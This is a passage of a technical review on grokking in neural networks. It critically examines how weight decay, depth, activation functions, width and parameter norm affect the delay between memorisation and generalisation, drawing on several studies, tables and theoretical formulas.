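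For a feature of strength 0.1, this limit is 0.012 with four matrices and 0.007 with six. For a feature of strength 0.01, the shallower network tolerates about 2.5 times as much decay as the deeper one. The deeper network tolerates more decay only when the feature's strength is above about 2.7. Fitting 1,882 separate training pairs is probably similar to learning a weak feature, since each pair contributes little to the average loss. The numbers don't carry over to a GELU network trained with a different loss, but the direction of the effect agrees with Manir and Rupa's results.

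The theory also predicts that the failure is abrupt. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) proves that, as λ rises, a linear network with one hidden layer gradually stops learning, while one with two or more stops abruptly. In the paper's example, learning stopped at λ of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and about 0.15 with two. The paper also reports the same kinds of transition in networks with activation functions. Manir and Rupa's depth-4 MLP behaved the same way, going from its shortest delay to complete failure when λ doubled.

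The jump occurs because, in networks with two or more hidden layers, the penalty outweighs the benefit when the weights are close enough to zero. If every layer has size $b$ and the network has $D$ hidden layers, then for small $b$ the benefit grows like $b^{D+1}$ and the penalty like $b^2$. Ziyin and Ueda conclude that zero is always a local minimum in these deeper networks, so a network whose weights have shrunk too far gets stuck there even if a better solution exists. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to data with several features and found that each feature has its own critical λ. As λ rises, the network loses the features one after another, gradually with one hidden layer and abruptly with more.

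Skip connections and normalisation weaken this mechanism. If decay shrinks the two layers inside a residual block, the block's input still passes through unchanged, and layer normalisation restores the scale of the next block's input. This would explain why the depth-8 networks could fit their data at λ = 0.002. Manir and Rupa call this kind of stabilisation necessary and sufficient for grokking at greater depths. It isn't sufficient, because two of the five stabilised networks memorised without grokking. They also haven't shown that it is necessary, since they never trained a plain depth-8 network at a lower λ.

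Ersoy and Wiesner also propose that such local minima cause grokking itself. They started a three-matrix linear network in a minimum where it had learned only one of two features. It stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data, whereas a network started at random learned both features in about 10. Random variation between small batches eventually pushed it out, and the escape time grew exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. They predict longer delays in deeper networks but trained only one depth. Their mechanism can't explain the delays in Manir and Rupa's networks, which trained on the full dataset at every step and so had no variation between batches.

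### Activation functions

Manir and Rupa compared GELU, ReLU and Tanh (a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1) in plain depth-4 MLPs, with five runs per combination. The delays below are means over the runs that grokked.

| Setting | GELU | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, λ = 0.002, η = 0.01, width 256 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5; 266,000 | 3 of 5; 242,667 |
| Addition, λ = 0.0005, η = 0.03, width 512 | 5 of 5; 45,600 | 5 of 5; 196,800 | 2 of 5; 188,000 |
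| Multiplication, λ = 0.001, width 512 | 5 of 5; 24,400 | 5 of 5; 93,200 | 3 of 5; 102,667 |

GELU performs worst in the first row and best in the other two, so the first setting alone would have suggested that GELU prevents grokking. The first row also undermines the claim about depth, because five plain depth-4 networks grokked at the same settings where the GELU networks failed.

Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to an interaction between the activation function and weight decay. The two addition settings also differ in learning rate and width, so the table alone can't establish this. The weight-decay sweep provides the missing evidence for GELU, since only λ changed and the same failure occurred at 0.002. There was no such sweep for ReLU or Tanh. The difference between Tanh's three successes and two could easily be due to chance.

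Decay shrinks the weights at similar speeds in the two addition settings, so speed is not what separates them. The product ηλ is 0.00002 in the first and 0.000015 in the second, a difference of only a third. But under SGD the learning rate η multiplies both the gradient and the decay, so the point at which they balance depends on λ and not on η, and λ is four times as large in the first setting.

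It is less clear why GELU tolerates less decay than the others. One possible reason is that it lets less of a weak signal through. Near zero, GELU passes on about half of its input and Tanh nearly all. ReLU blocks negative inputs, which reduces the typical signal to about 71%. Over four layers, these factors compound to 1/16 for GELU, 1/4 for ReLU and about 1 for Tanh. This matches the order of successes in the first row, but with so few runs the match could be luck.

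GELU's advantage at weaker decay is better supported than the gap between Transformers and MLPs. At λ = 0.0005, GELU was 4.3 times as fast as ReLU (Welch's test, p ≈ 0.02). On multiplication, at twice that λ, it was 3.8 times as fast (p ≈ 0.03). The two tasks are nearly the same for these networks, so the second result mainly tests a different λ. Both activations took about half as long at the larger λ, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Manir and Rupa's factor of 6.9, from single runs, compares a GELU network at λ = 0.001 with a ReLU network at λ = 0.0005. At equal λ, the delays in that experiment were 54,000 and 180,000 steps, a factor of 3.3.

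Manir and Rupa suggest that GELU is faster because it is smooth. Tanh is also smooth, but it was about as slow as ReLU and failed more often, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation.

Other work suggests that many activation functions allow generalisation under suitable settings. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained MLPs with one hidden layer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, using AdamW with λ = 1 throughout. Networks with ReLU, GELU, Tanh, SiLU (another smooth relative of ReLU) and a squaring function each averaged at least 99.4% accuracy on unseen pairs over three runs. Swaroop does not report how long generalisation was delayed. The solutions differed in form, as the ReLU networks learned input weights that jump between two levels like a square wave, and the Tanh networks combined the phases of their waves by a somewhat different rule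 from the rest.

An activation function can also suit the task itself. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) proved that a network with sine activations can add any fixed number of terms exactly with two hidden units, whereas a ReLU network's width must grow in proportion to the number of terms. Their sine networks also generalised consistently better than ReLU networks, though this result doesn't address how long generalisation takes.

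### Depth and size in other studies

In *Deep Grokking* (2024), Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi presented the earlier evidence that deeper networks grok more. They trained ReLU MLPs with 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognise handwritten digits. With 5,000 training images, training and test accuracy both rose later in the deeper networks. With 7,000, the 4-layer network generalised without a marked delay, while the deeper networks' test accuracy rose in two separate stages.

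Fan and colleagues held λ at 0.01 for all three depths and varied it only in a separate experiment. They also started every network with weights eight times their usual size, a known way to induce grokking on such data. In a plain ReLU network, this scaling compounds with depth, multiplying the initial output by about 8⁴ (4,096) with four layers and about 8¹² (69 billion) with twelve. The deeper networks therefore started with far larger outputs, which could explain their longer delays even if depth had no other effect.

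Researchers have studied width more, mostly in Transformers. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, trained two-layer Transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, with λ fixed at 0.00001. After the same number of steps, somewhat wider networks fitted the training data but had high test loss, and still wider ones generalised. They called this "model-wise grokking". *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that wider one-layer Transformers need less training data to generalise.

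Song and Ye (2026) explain in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* how a network's size can determine whether generalisation is delayed. They trained two-layer Transformers of many widths on half of the division table, with ten runs per size and the other training settings fixed. The smallest networks learned neither the training nor the test data. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Even larger networks memorised first and generalised later.

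To explain this pattern, Song and Ye measured how long networks of each size take to generalise on division and how long they take to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Both times fall as networks grow, but memorisation time falls faster at first. A delay should appear once memorisation takes less time than generalisation. Across ten moduli, the network sizes at which the delay was predicted to begin were in almost the same order as the observed sizes, although the delay typically began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

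A larger network can therefore have a grokking delay and still generalise sooner than a smaller one that has none. In Song and Ye's fit, doubling the number of parameters cuts the time to generalise by slightly more than half. The delay appears because memorisation speeds up even more. Their fit also predicts that above a modulus of about 168, networks of any size should show no consistent delay. They found exceptions up to 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199.

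Song and Ye varied λ in a separate sweep and found that the two times still predicted where the delay began, but with an offset that varied between settings. They also varied depth, but could identify both the predicted and observed starting points in only two cases, too few to support a conclusion.

Verma varied λ and network size together, with the learning rate fixed. At λ = 1, a four-layer Transformer with 0.82 million parameters grokked reliably, while a twelve-layer one with 85 million collapsed, with all its attention heads behaving identically. The smaller network collapsed this way only at λ = 10. This fits the idea that deeper networks tolerate less decay, but the larger network was also six times as wide, and the learning rate may have been too high for a network a hundred times the size.

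## How does weight decay set the length of the delay?

Stronger weight decay shortens the delay, often in close proportion, as long as the network can still fit its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a linear model that also shows why the delay scales this way.

### Ridge regression

The model's output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input, $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, and training lowers the squared error plus the L2 penalty. Suppose the model has 1,000 weights and is trained on 100 examples. The gradient of the training error is then a weighted sum of the 100 examples' feature vectors, so it has no component in the 900 directions perpendicular to them. Moving $\theta$ in one of those directions changes the outputs for new inputs but not for the training examples.

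Let $\theta_\perp$ be the part of θ that lies in these unconstrained directions. Only weight decay acts on it:

$$\theta_\perp^{(t)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_\perp^{(0)}.$$

In a constrained direction, the gradient does most of the work. If the training error has curvature $h$ there, the distance to the final value shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta(h+\lambda)$ per step. The model therefore fits its training data while $\theta_\perp$ still holds nearly all the random values it started with, and these values spoil its predictions on new inputs. The squared error they cause shrinks by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ per step, so a fall from $E_0$ to $E$ takes about

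$$t \approx \frac{\ln(E_0/E)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, a squared error of 100 in an unconstrained direction takes 4.6/0.0002, or about 23,000 steps, to fall to 1. In a constrained direction with $h=1$, it takes 22 steps. Halving λ doubles the time in the unconstrained direction and leaves the other almost unchanged, whereas halving η doubles both.

The starting error matters much less because the delay grows only with its logarithm, so starting from 10,000 instead of 100 only doubles the time. But if all the weights start at zero, weight decay has nothing to remove in the unconstrained directions, and this source of delay disappears. Xu and colleagues point out that, for small λ, the slow phase ends at the same solution as training from zero without weight decay.

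### What the theorem proves

Xu and colleagues prove their result for any target function that the model can represent exactly. Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is still at least ε, and $t_2$ the first step at which the error on new data is down to some level $c \ge \epsilon$. With $n$ examples, $m$ features and starting weights of variance ν², they show that with high probability

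$$t_1 \le \frac{n}{2\eta\mu}\ln\frac{6b^2\lVert\theta^{(0)}\rVert^2}{\epsilon}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\big(\sqrt{c/s}+\lVert\theta^*\rVert\big)^2}.$$

Here $\mu/n$ is the smallest curvature among the constrained directions, $b$ is an upper limit on the length of a feature vector, $\theta^*$ holds the target function's weights, and $s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Only the second bound contains λ, so a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. The error on new data still eventually falls below ε.

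The theorem requires a small λ, sufficiently more features than examples, and enough examples for the final solution to be accurate. The last condition matters because weight decay shrinks the weights toward zero in directions the training examples don't constrain, whatever the correct values are. If the target function depends heavily on those directions, the model will never predict it well.

Xu and colleagues ran experiments with 100 examples, 1,000 random features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. For these settings, their bound implies that generalisation happens no earlier than about step 12,000. When the researchers varied λ, the number of examples and the scale of the starting weights, the measured times changed as the bounds predict.

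They then trained two-layer ReLU networks, updating only the output layer in one experiment, which amounts to ridge regression on random features, and both layers in another. Smaller λ lengthened the delay in both experiments. The second is an easy test, though, because its target was the zero function, and weight decay pushes the network towards that function by shrinking its weights to zero. In modular addition, the same shrinkage would produce a network that gives all 97 answers the same score.

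Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the two phases also occur for much more general losses. When λ is very small, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until the gradient vanishes. After a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift through solutions with equally low training loss towards those with smaller norm. Xu and colleagues note that this proof doesn't show that the first solution generalises badly or the last one well.

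Some evidence suggests that unconstrained directions, those that leave the training outputs unchanged, matter in networks that learn modular addition. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules, several of which do not follow the gradient of the loss. Some rules fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 passes through the data. Across nine configurations with three seeds each, the amount of weight remaining in unconstrained directions did not overlap between the runs that failed and the runs that grokked. Two constructed rules come closer to testing cause and effect. The network did not grok under a rule with a fixed orthogonal component, a constant sideways push that can hold weight in those directions, but it did grok when the push faded during training.

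### Converting λ between optimisers

The ridge formula applies to gradient descent without momentum. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, extends it to momentum, which carries a fraction β of each update into the next. If the L2 penalty is part of the gradient, as is usual with SGD, momentum also carries forward the pull towards zero. Each pull then has a total effect of $1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots = 1/(1-\beta)$ times its original size. If weight decay acts separately, as in AdamW, momentum does not amplify it. A weight on which nothing but decay acts therefore falls to 1/e, or 37%, of its size in a decay time of

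$$\tau_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}, \qquad \tau_{\text{AdamW}} = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Kim also measured the delay on modular addition and found it almost exactly proportional to the first expression, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes.

At Manir and Rupa's best settings, the decay time is 200 steps for the Transformer and 3,333 for the MLP. The ratio is about 17, which replaces their figure of 5,000. Under AdamW with the Transformer's learning rate, λ = 0.3 would shrink weights as fast as the MLP's best setting does.

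Even 17 may be too high, because the Transformer's best λ is so uncertain. If λ = 0.5 were better than 5, the ratio would be below 2.

Kim's theory does not cover adaptive optimisers, and the ridge argument isn't exact for them. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so a steady gradient of (1, 0.1) produces an update of roughly (1, 1). This changes the update's direction, and part of the update can fall in directions that the data don't constrain. Weight decay is therefore not the only influence on the weights in those directions, and the decay time is only a guide to how fast they shrink there.

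### The Norm-Separation Delay Law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar formula for neural networks. They assume that a network first reaches a memorising solution with a large norm and that weight decay then shrinks it to a generalising solution with a smaller one. Their law gives the delay as

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right),$$

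where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor", and the two norms are those at memorisation and after grokking. The contraction rate γ is ηλ for SGD and at least ηλ for AdamW.

The upper bound comes from assuming that the gradient vanishes once the network fits its data. Apart from noise, each step then shrinks the squared norm by at least a fraction ηλ, which limits how long the norm can take to reach its lower value. For the lower bound, Truong and colleagues consider only optimisers that cannot shrink the squared norm by more than a fixed multiple of ηλ per step. The number of steps these optimisers need to reach the same value is therefore at least proportional to 1/(ηλ).

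Both bounds are on the time the norm takes to shrink. Truong and colleagues assume that test loss stays high until the norm reaches its final level, then drops. They also assume that the network behaves almost linearly near its solution and that the optimiser can memorise the data, which SGD failed to do at AdamW's settings. The proof further requires η to be at most λ/L, where $L$ limits the curvature of the loss. The ridge example above exceeds this limit a hundredfold and still has a long delay, so grokking does not require the condition.

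The evidence comes from 293 runs, 258 of them on modular addition. The standard set-up is a one-layer Transformer of width 128, trained with AdamW on half the addition table in batches of 512. These are the results for different values of the weight decay λ, with modulus 97, learning rate η = 0.001 and ten runs per value. The delays are calculated from the norm-adjusted times in the paper.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Delay after memorisation | Delay in decay times |
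|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | none | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | about 12,100 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | about 4,200 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | about 2,150 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | about 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | – |
| 5 | none | – | – | – |

As λ rose from 0.1 to 1, the delay fell about twelvefold, so in this range it is close to inversely proportional to λ. Truong and colleagues note that the grokking step fell only sixfold, and attribute the shortfall to changes in the norm ratio. Most of the shortfall arises because the grokking step includes the time to memorise, which accounts for about half the total at λ = 1.

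The law fits the dependence on the learning rate much less well. With λ fixed at 1, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have lengthened the time to grokking about twentyfold. The time rose from 840 steps to 100,350, a factor of 119. Truong and colleagues report a good straight-line fit to 1/η (R² = 0.92), but the line has an intercept of about −10,700 and gives a negative grokking time at η = 0.002. The law can hold better over a narrower range. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, at λ = 3, the grokking time changed sevenfold over a tenfold range of learning rates.

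To test whether the delay depends on the logarithm of the norm ratio, Truong and colleagues varied the modulus from 53 to 127. The measured delay correlated strongly with the prediction (r = 0.91), but the two were not proportional: the logarithm fell by a factor of 1.7, while the delay fell by a factor of 3.6. The amount of training data is also a confound. Training used half of each table, so there was almost six times as much data at modulus 127 as at 53, and more data shortens the delay regardless of the norms.

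The multiplication runs raise another doubt. All 20 grokked, but at modulus 97 the average delay was 3,320 steps, compared with 950 for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the richer structure of multiplication, which they say takes a larger norm to memorise. But the two tasks are nearly the same for these networks, apart from the pairs that contain a zero. Unless those few pairs have a very large effect, something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

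The law fits better in a case where there was no delay. In sparse parity, the network must determine whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. An MLP learned this without delay in all 15 runs, and its norm was larger at the end than at memorisation. The law predicts no delay when there is no excess norm to remove.

Two further results suggest that the norm does not simply decay. Decay alone would shrink the *squared* norm at a rate of 2ηλ, or 0.002 per step at the standard settings. The fitted rate was 0.0014, which is 30% slower, presumably because the gradient keeps rebuilding useful weights. Truong and colleagues conclude instead that AdamW amplifies the decay by 41%, because they compare the fitted rate with ηλ = 0.001, the decay rate of the unsquared norm. When they used the law to predict the delay in 60 runs at one setting, the average error was 35%, and the predicted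 delay was nearly always too long. Always guessing the mean delay would have given an error of about 15%, because the delays varied by only about 19%.

### Manir and Rupa's sweeps

Manir and Rupa varied λ separately for their four-layer MLP and their Transformer, with three runs per value and up to 400,000 steps per run. The last column gives each mean delay divided by the decay time at that setting.

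| Network and λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | Delay in decay times |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 0.00001 | 0 of 3 (memorised) | – | – |
| MLP, 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 5.8 |
| MLP, 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 ± 36,056 | 6.6 |
| MLP, 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 ± 7,572 | 6.8 |
| MLP, 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 ± 5,033 | 7.6 |
| MLP, 0.002 | 0 of 3 (did not fit the data) | – | – |
| MLP, 0.005 | 0 of 3 (did not fit the data) | – | – |
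| Transformer, 0.01 | 0 of 3 (memorised) | – | – |
| Transformer, 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 ± 141,454 | 20 |
| Transformer, 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 ± 17,010 | 18 |
| Transformer, 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 ± 12,166 | 44 |
| Transformer, 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 ± 42,771 | 131 |
| Transformer, 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 ± 10,583 | 120 |

The MLP's delay follows the inverse law closely. Raising λ tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, cut the delay by a factor of 8.7, and the delay stayed between about six and eight decay times wherever the MLP grokked. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that learn several tasks at once. Grokking took about 98,000 steps at λ = 0.1 with two tasks, and 28,000 to 45,000 at λ between 0.2 and 0.3.

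The Transformer's delay follows the law only at weak decay. A fivefold increase in λ, from 0.1 to 0.5, cut the delay by a factor of 5.7, although the large spread at λ = 0.1 makes this figure imprecise. From 0.5 to 5 the delay shows no clear trend, whereas the law predicts a tenfold fall to about 3,500 steps. Decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about $10^{52}$ in 120 decay times, so slowly fading leftover weights can't explain the delay at λ = 5, and some other process must be delaying generalisation.

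Weight decay also doesn't explain why the delay lasts many more decay times in some experiments than in others. With AdamW at λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the delay was about 12,100 steps for Truong and colleagues' Transformer and 202,667 for Manir and Rupa's. The decay time is 10,000 steps in both cases, so the delays lasted about 1.2 and 20 decay times. The norm ratio probably doesn't explain the difference. If the constant factor in the delay law is about 1, a delay of 20 decay times requires the squared norm to fall by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, but it fell only about sevenfold in Truong and colleagues' runs. A more likely reason is that one Transformer trained on half the table and the other on a fifth.

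A delay that halves when λ doubles is also weak evidence about how a network comes to generalise. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that the delay scales as 1/(ηλ) both in models whose features never change and in networks that learn new features.

### The two ends of the range

Manir and Rupa describe a narrow "Goldilocks" zone of weight decay and say that too little or too much prevents generalisation. For the MLP, they place the zone between 0.0005 and 0.001. But all the MLPs at λ = 0.0001 also grokked, only later, and the inverse law predicts the failures at the lower end for runs of this length. If grokking takes seven decay times, an MLP with λ = 0.00001 would need about 2.3 million steps, nearly six times the length of the runs. With λ = 0.00005 it would need about 470,000, slightly more than the length of the runs, and one run in three grokked before the end. By the same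 reasoning, the Transformer at λ = 0.01 would need about two million steps.

The failed runs at λ = 0.01 in Truong and colleagues' experiments are even less informative, because they lasted 15,000 steps and the decay time is 100,000. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a gap between the earlier and later norms, but the norm hardly had time to fall in so few steps. Verma's small Transformer trained for about six times as many steps and grokked on addition in roughly half the runs at λ = 0.016.

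None of these sweeps therefore shows a minimum λ below which grokking is impossible. The first published example of grokking used no weight decay, although the inverse law, taken literally, implies an infinite delay at λ = 0. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, also found delayed generalisation in a linear classifier trained without weight decay. Weight decay thus controls the speed of only one of the mechanisms that lead to generalisation.

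The upper end of the λ range is a real limit. At λ = 0.002, the MLPs failed to fit their data in 60,000 steps, which is 36 decay times. If they had fitted the data, the inverse law would have predicted a delay of about 13,000 steps. The MLP's best λ is only half this value, and the limit is abrupt, so that λ is a risky default for any other network.

Manir and Rupa found no such limit with their Transformer, which grokked in every run at λ = 5, the largest value they tried. Truong and colleagues trained a Transformer at the same learning rate, but seven of ten runs failed at λ = 2 and all ten failed at λ = 5. The same team's Transformer in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* did not fail at λ = 2. Both that Transformer and Manir and Rupa's used all their training data in every update, so small batches may lower the limit, although the networks differ in other ways too.

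The strength of the pattern in the data also matters. In Gning and Dohmatob's toy classifier, a λ of just 0.00001 prevented grokking when the informative feature was very weak. With a stronger feature, the classifier grokked at every λ they show for that case.

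## Is there a parameter norm at which networks grok?

The evidence indicates that a network usually has to shrink before it generalises if it has memorised its data at a large parameter norm. But there is no single norm at which networks start to generalise, and shrinking alone cannot change a network's answers. Manir and Rupa make a stronger claim, that a network's width appears to set a threshold norm, and that architecture, activation function and optimiser do not. If there were such a threshold, weight decay, optimiser and architecture would matter mainly through how quickly they bring the norm down to it.

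### Where the idea comes from

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) measured how loss depends on the parameter norm. They rescaled the parameters to a chosen norm after every training step, so that only the parameters' direction could change. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Test loss was lowest near that norm and rose on both sides.

Above $w_c$, the weight norm near which the good solutions lie, a network can fit its training data in many ways that generalise badly. If it starts there, it finds one of these bad solutions nearby. The gradient then almost vanishes, so only weight decay still reduces the norm. If the norm starts at $w_0$, it takes about $\ln(w_0/w_c)$ decay times to reach $w_c$. The later Norm-Separation Delay Law has the same form.

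Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the size of the starting weights in a small network trained to imitate another of the same shape. With starting weights at half the usual size, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay they tried, including zero. At twice the usual size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with a weight decay of 0.03 and sooner with a weight decay of 1.

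Larger starting weights also delayed generalisation on ordinary tasks, such as recognising digits after training on 1,000 images and classifying film reviews. A network that predicted a property of molecules generalised late when its starting weights were three times the usual size, even though it had no weight decay. Liu and colleagues infer that the network was implicitly regularised in some way.

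Arithmetic networks grok even with ordinary starting weights. The explanation in *Omnigrok* is that the norm a network needs depends on its embeddings. With random embeddings, the later layers have to sort roughly $p^2$ unrelated pairs, where $p$ is the modulus. With orderly embeddings they have to sort only about $p$ sums, which takes smaller weights. So $w_c$ falls as the embeddings improve. For a simplified model of addition, the time to generalise becomes

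$$t = \frac{L + h\tan\varphi}{\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $L$ is the fall in the logarithm of the norm, $h$ is how far the embeddings have to improve, and $\varphi$ describes how strongly the training loss resists that improvement. More training data makes $\varphi$ smaller. The original account therefore involved both the norm and a change in what the network represents.

The most direct test used a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113. In normal training, its parameter norm rose during memorisation, then fell below its starting value as the network generalised. When Liu and colleagues kept the architecture the same but held the norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value throughout, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

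### Six networks, one run each

Manir and Rupa recorded the norm of six networks every 2,000 steps. They report the root mean square (RMS) of the parameters, which is about 0.022 at grokking for the five networks of width 512. The last column below gives the equivalent sum of squared parameters, using parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network | Delay in steps | RMS norm at grokking | Sum of squares |
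|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, GELU, λ = 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 | 640 |
| MLP, GELU, λ = 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 | 580 |
| MLP, ReLU, λ = 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 | 550 |
| Transformer, λ = 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 | 2,100 |
| Transformer, λ = 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 | 830 |
| MLP, GELU, width 256, two layers | 32,000 | 0.0695 | 880 |

Manir and Rupa report a width-512 result of 0.0219 ± 0.0032. The three MLPs agree to within 8%, but the two Transformers have the highest and lowest values, which differ by a factor of 1.6. The Transformers have the same architecture but different weight decay, and a threshold set by width should not depend on weight decay. With one run per network, the difference could also be chance.

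The apparent effect of width depends on how the norm is measured. The narrow network's RMS norm is three times the average of the wider networks, but it also has far fewer parameters. Its sum of squares is within the wider networks' range. The narrow network also differs from the others in depth, learning rate and weight decay, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of width with either measure.

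Even close agreement would not show that the norm triggers grokking. According to Manir and Rupa, all six norms fall quickly towards a low plateau, and grokking occurs when they are near the bottom. Anything that happens late in such a run will happen near the plateau norm, whatever causes it. The Transformer at λ = 5 grokked 60 decay times after memorising, and its norm had probably settled long before then.

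The comparison of activation functions has a similar gap. The ReLU and GELU networks grokked at nearly the same norm, and Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function controls how fast weight decay brings a network to that norm. But at equal λ and η, where the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long to grok, weight decay shrinks both networks' weights by the same fraction at each step. If the ReLU network's norm fell more slowly, its gradient updates must have offset more of the decay, and the norm does not explain why.

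### A threshold that makes predictions

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong and colleagues treat grokking as the moment when a falling norm first crosses a threshold. Let $V$ be the squared parameter norm, $V_{\text{mem}}$ its value at memorisation and $V_\star$ its value when test accuracy passes 50%. Their law is

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

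Weight decay alone would shrink $V$ at a rate of $2\eta\lambda$ per step, and κ is the measured rate divided by $2\eta\lambda$. The same team's earlier Norm-Separation Delay Law needed the final norm, which is known only after grokking, whereas the new law can make predictions as soon as the network has memorised its data.

Truong and colleagues estimated both constants at one setting (η = 0.001, λ = 1, modulus 97) and found κ = 0.252 and $V_\star$ = 2,501. With these values, a network that memorises at $V$ = 11,800 should grok about 3,100 steps later. They tested the law on 26 one-layer Transformers trained with other learning rates and weight decays. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the mean error was 17.7%, slightly less than the 20% variation between runs at the same setting.

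The error was 18.0% when they added MLPs to the test and 23.3% when they also added other moduli. They present the first result as a transfer from a Transformer to an MLP, but four of the ten runs at the calibration setting were MLPs, so the law was already calibrated partly on MLPs.

Most of the law's accuracy comes from the factor $1/(\eta\lambda)$. At the calibration setting, the Transformer grokked after about 3,000 steps, which suggests the rule that grokking takes $3/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. This rule omits the norm, yet its predictions differ from the median grokking times at the nine test settings by only 23% on average. In a separate regression by Truong and colleagues, the logarithm of the norm ratio explained 8% of the variation in delay.

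The threshold also varies: across 15 settings of the one-layer Transformer, the local $V_\star$ ranged from about 1,200 at modulus 53 to 3,300 at modulus 113. The ratio $V_\star/V_{\text{mem}}$ was steadier, at 0.195 for the Transformer and 0.272 for the MLP. But if this ratio is fixed for each architecture, the logarithm in the law is a constant and the delay no longer depends on the norm. The delay is then about 3.4 decay times for the Transformer and 3.1 for the MLP, which fits the similar speeds that Truong and colleagues found for these two networks.

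Using a local threshold does not make the law hold across moduli either. The Transformer took a median of 8,100 steps to grok at modulus 53 and 2,600 at modulus 113, a factor of 3.1, but the logarithms of the norm ratios differ by a factor of only 1.3. The larger modulus also had more training data, as in the team's earlier sweep, and this is probably the main reason for the difference.

### Where architecture enters

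In this law, architecture can change the delay through the norm ratio and κ. Truong and colleagues estimated κ in two ways. The simpler one fits a straight line to the logarithm of $V$. The other allows for a floor, because under AdamW the norm levels off where weight decay and the gradient updates balance.

| Network | κ, straight line | κ, with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer Transformer | 0.24 | 0.55 |
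| MLP | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Two-layer Transformer, no layer normalisation or biases | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Two-layer Transformer, layer normalisation and biases | 0.18 | – |

Taken at face value, the straight-line figures imply that two variants of a two-layer Transformer can differ twofold in delay at the same η, λ and norm ratio. The variants also had different starting weights, so normalisation may not be the cause.

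But the straight-line κ depends on more than the architecture. The fit runs from memorisation to grokking, so if a network levels off early or groks late, the fit includes more of the flat stretch and gives a lower κ. κ therefore partly reflects the delay it is supposed to explain. Allowing for the floor reverses the order of the first two networks, and the MLP then contracts fastest.

Truong and colleagues also reached opposite conclusions about AdamW in their two papers. In March, they concluded from a contraction rate of 0.0014 per step that AdamW speeds up the decay. In May, they reported κ = 0.24, which is a rate of 0.00048 at the same η and λ, and concluded that AdamW slows the decay about fourfold.

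Much of this threefold difference arises because the March fit includes a floor and the May fit does not. With a floor, the May rate is 0.0011. The remaining difference may come from the different training fractions and batch sizes.

The two papers reach opposite conclusions because only the May paper compares the contraction rate with 2ηλ, the rate of pure decay. Contraction is slower than pure decay in both papers, at 0.70 and 0.55 of its rate. An appendix to the May paper includes an argument that this fraction must be at least 1, but every value measured in the paper is lower.

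### Freezing the norm

Truong and colleagues tested whether shrinkage causes grokking by intervening in one-layer Transformers at memorisation, with three runs per condition. The last column gives the angle between the final parameters and those at memorisation.

| Change at memorisation | Grokked | Final angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 75–80° |
| All parameters multiplied by 0.9 once | 3 of 3 | 75–80° |
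| Norm held at its current value | 0 of 3 | 13° |
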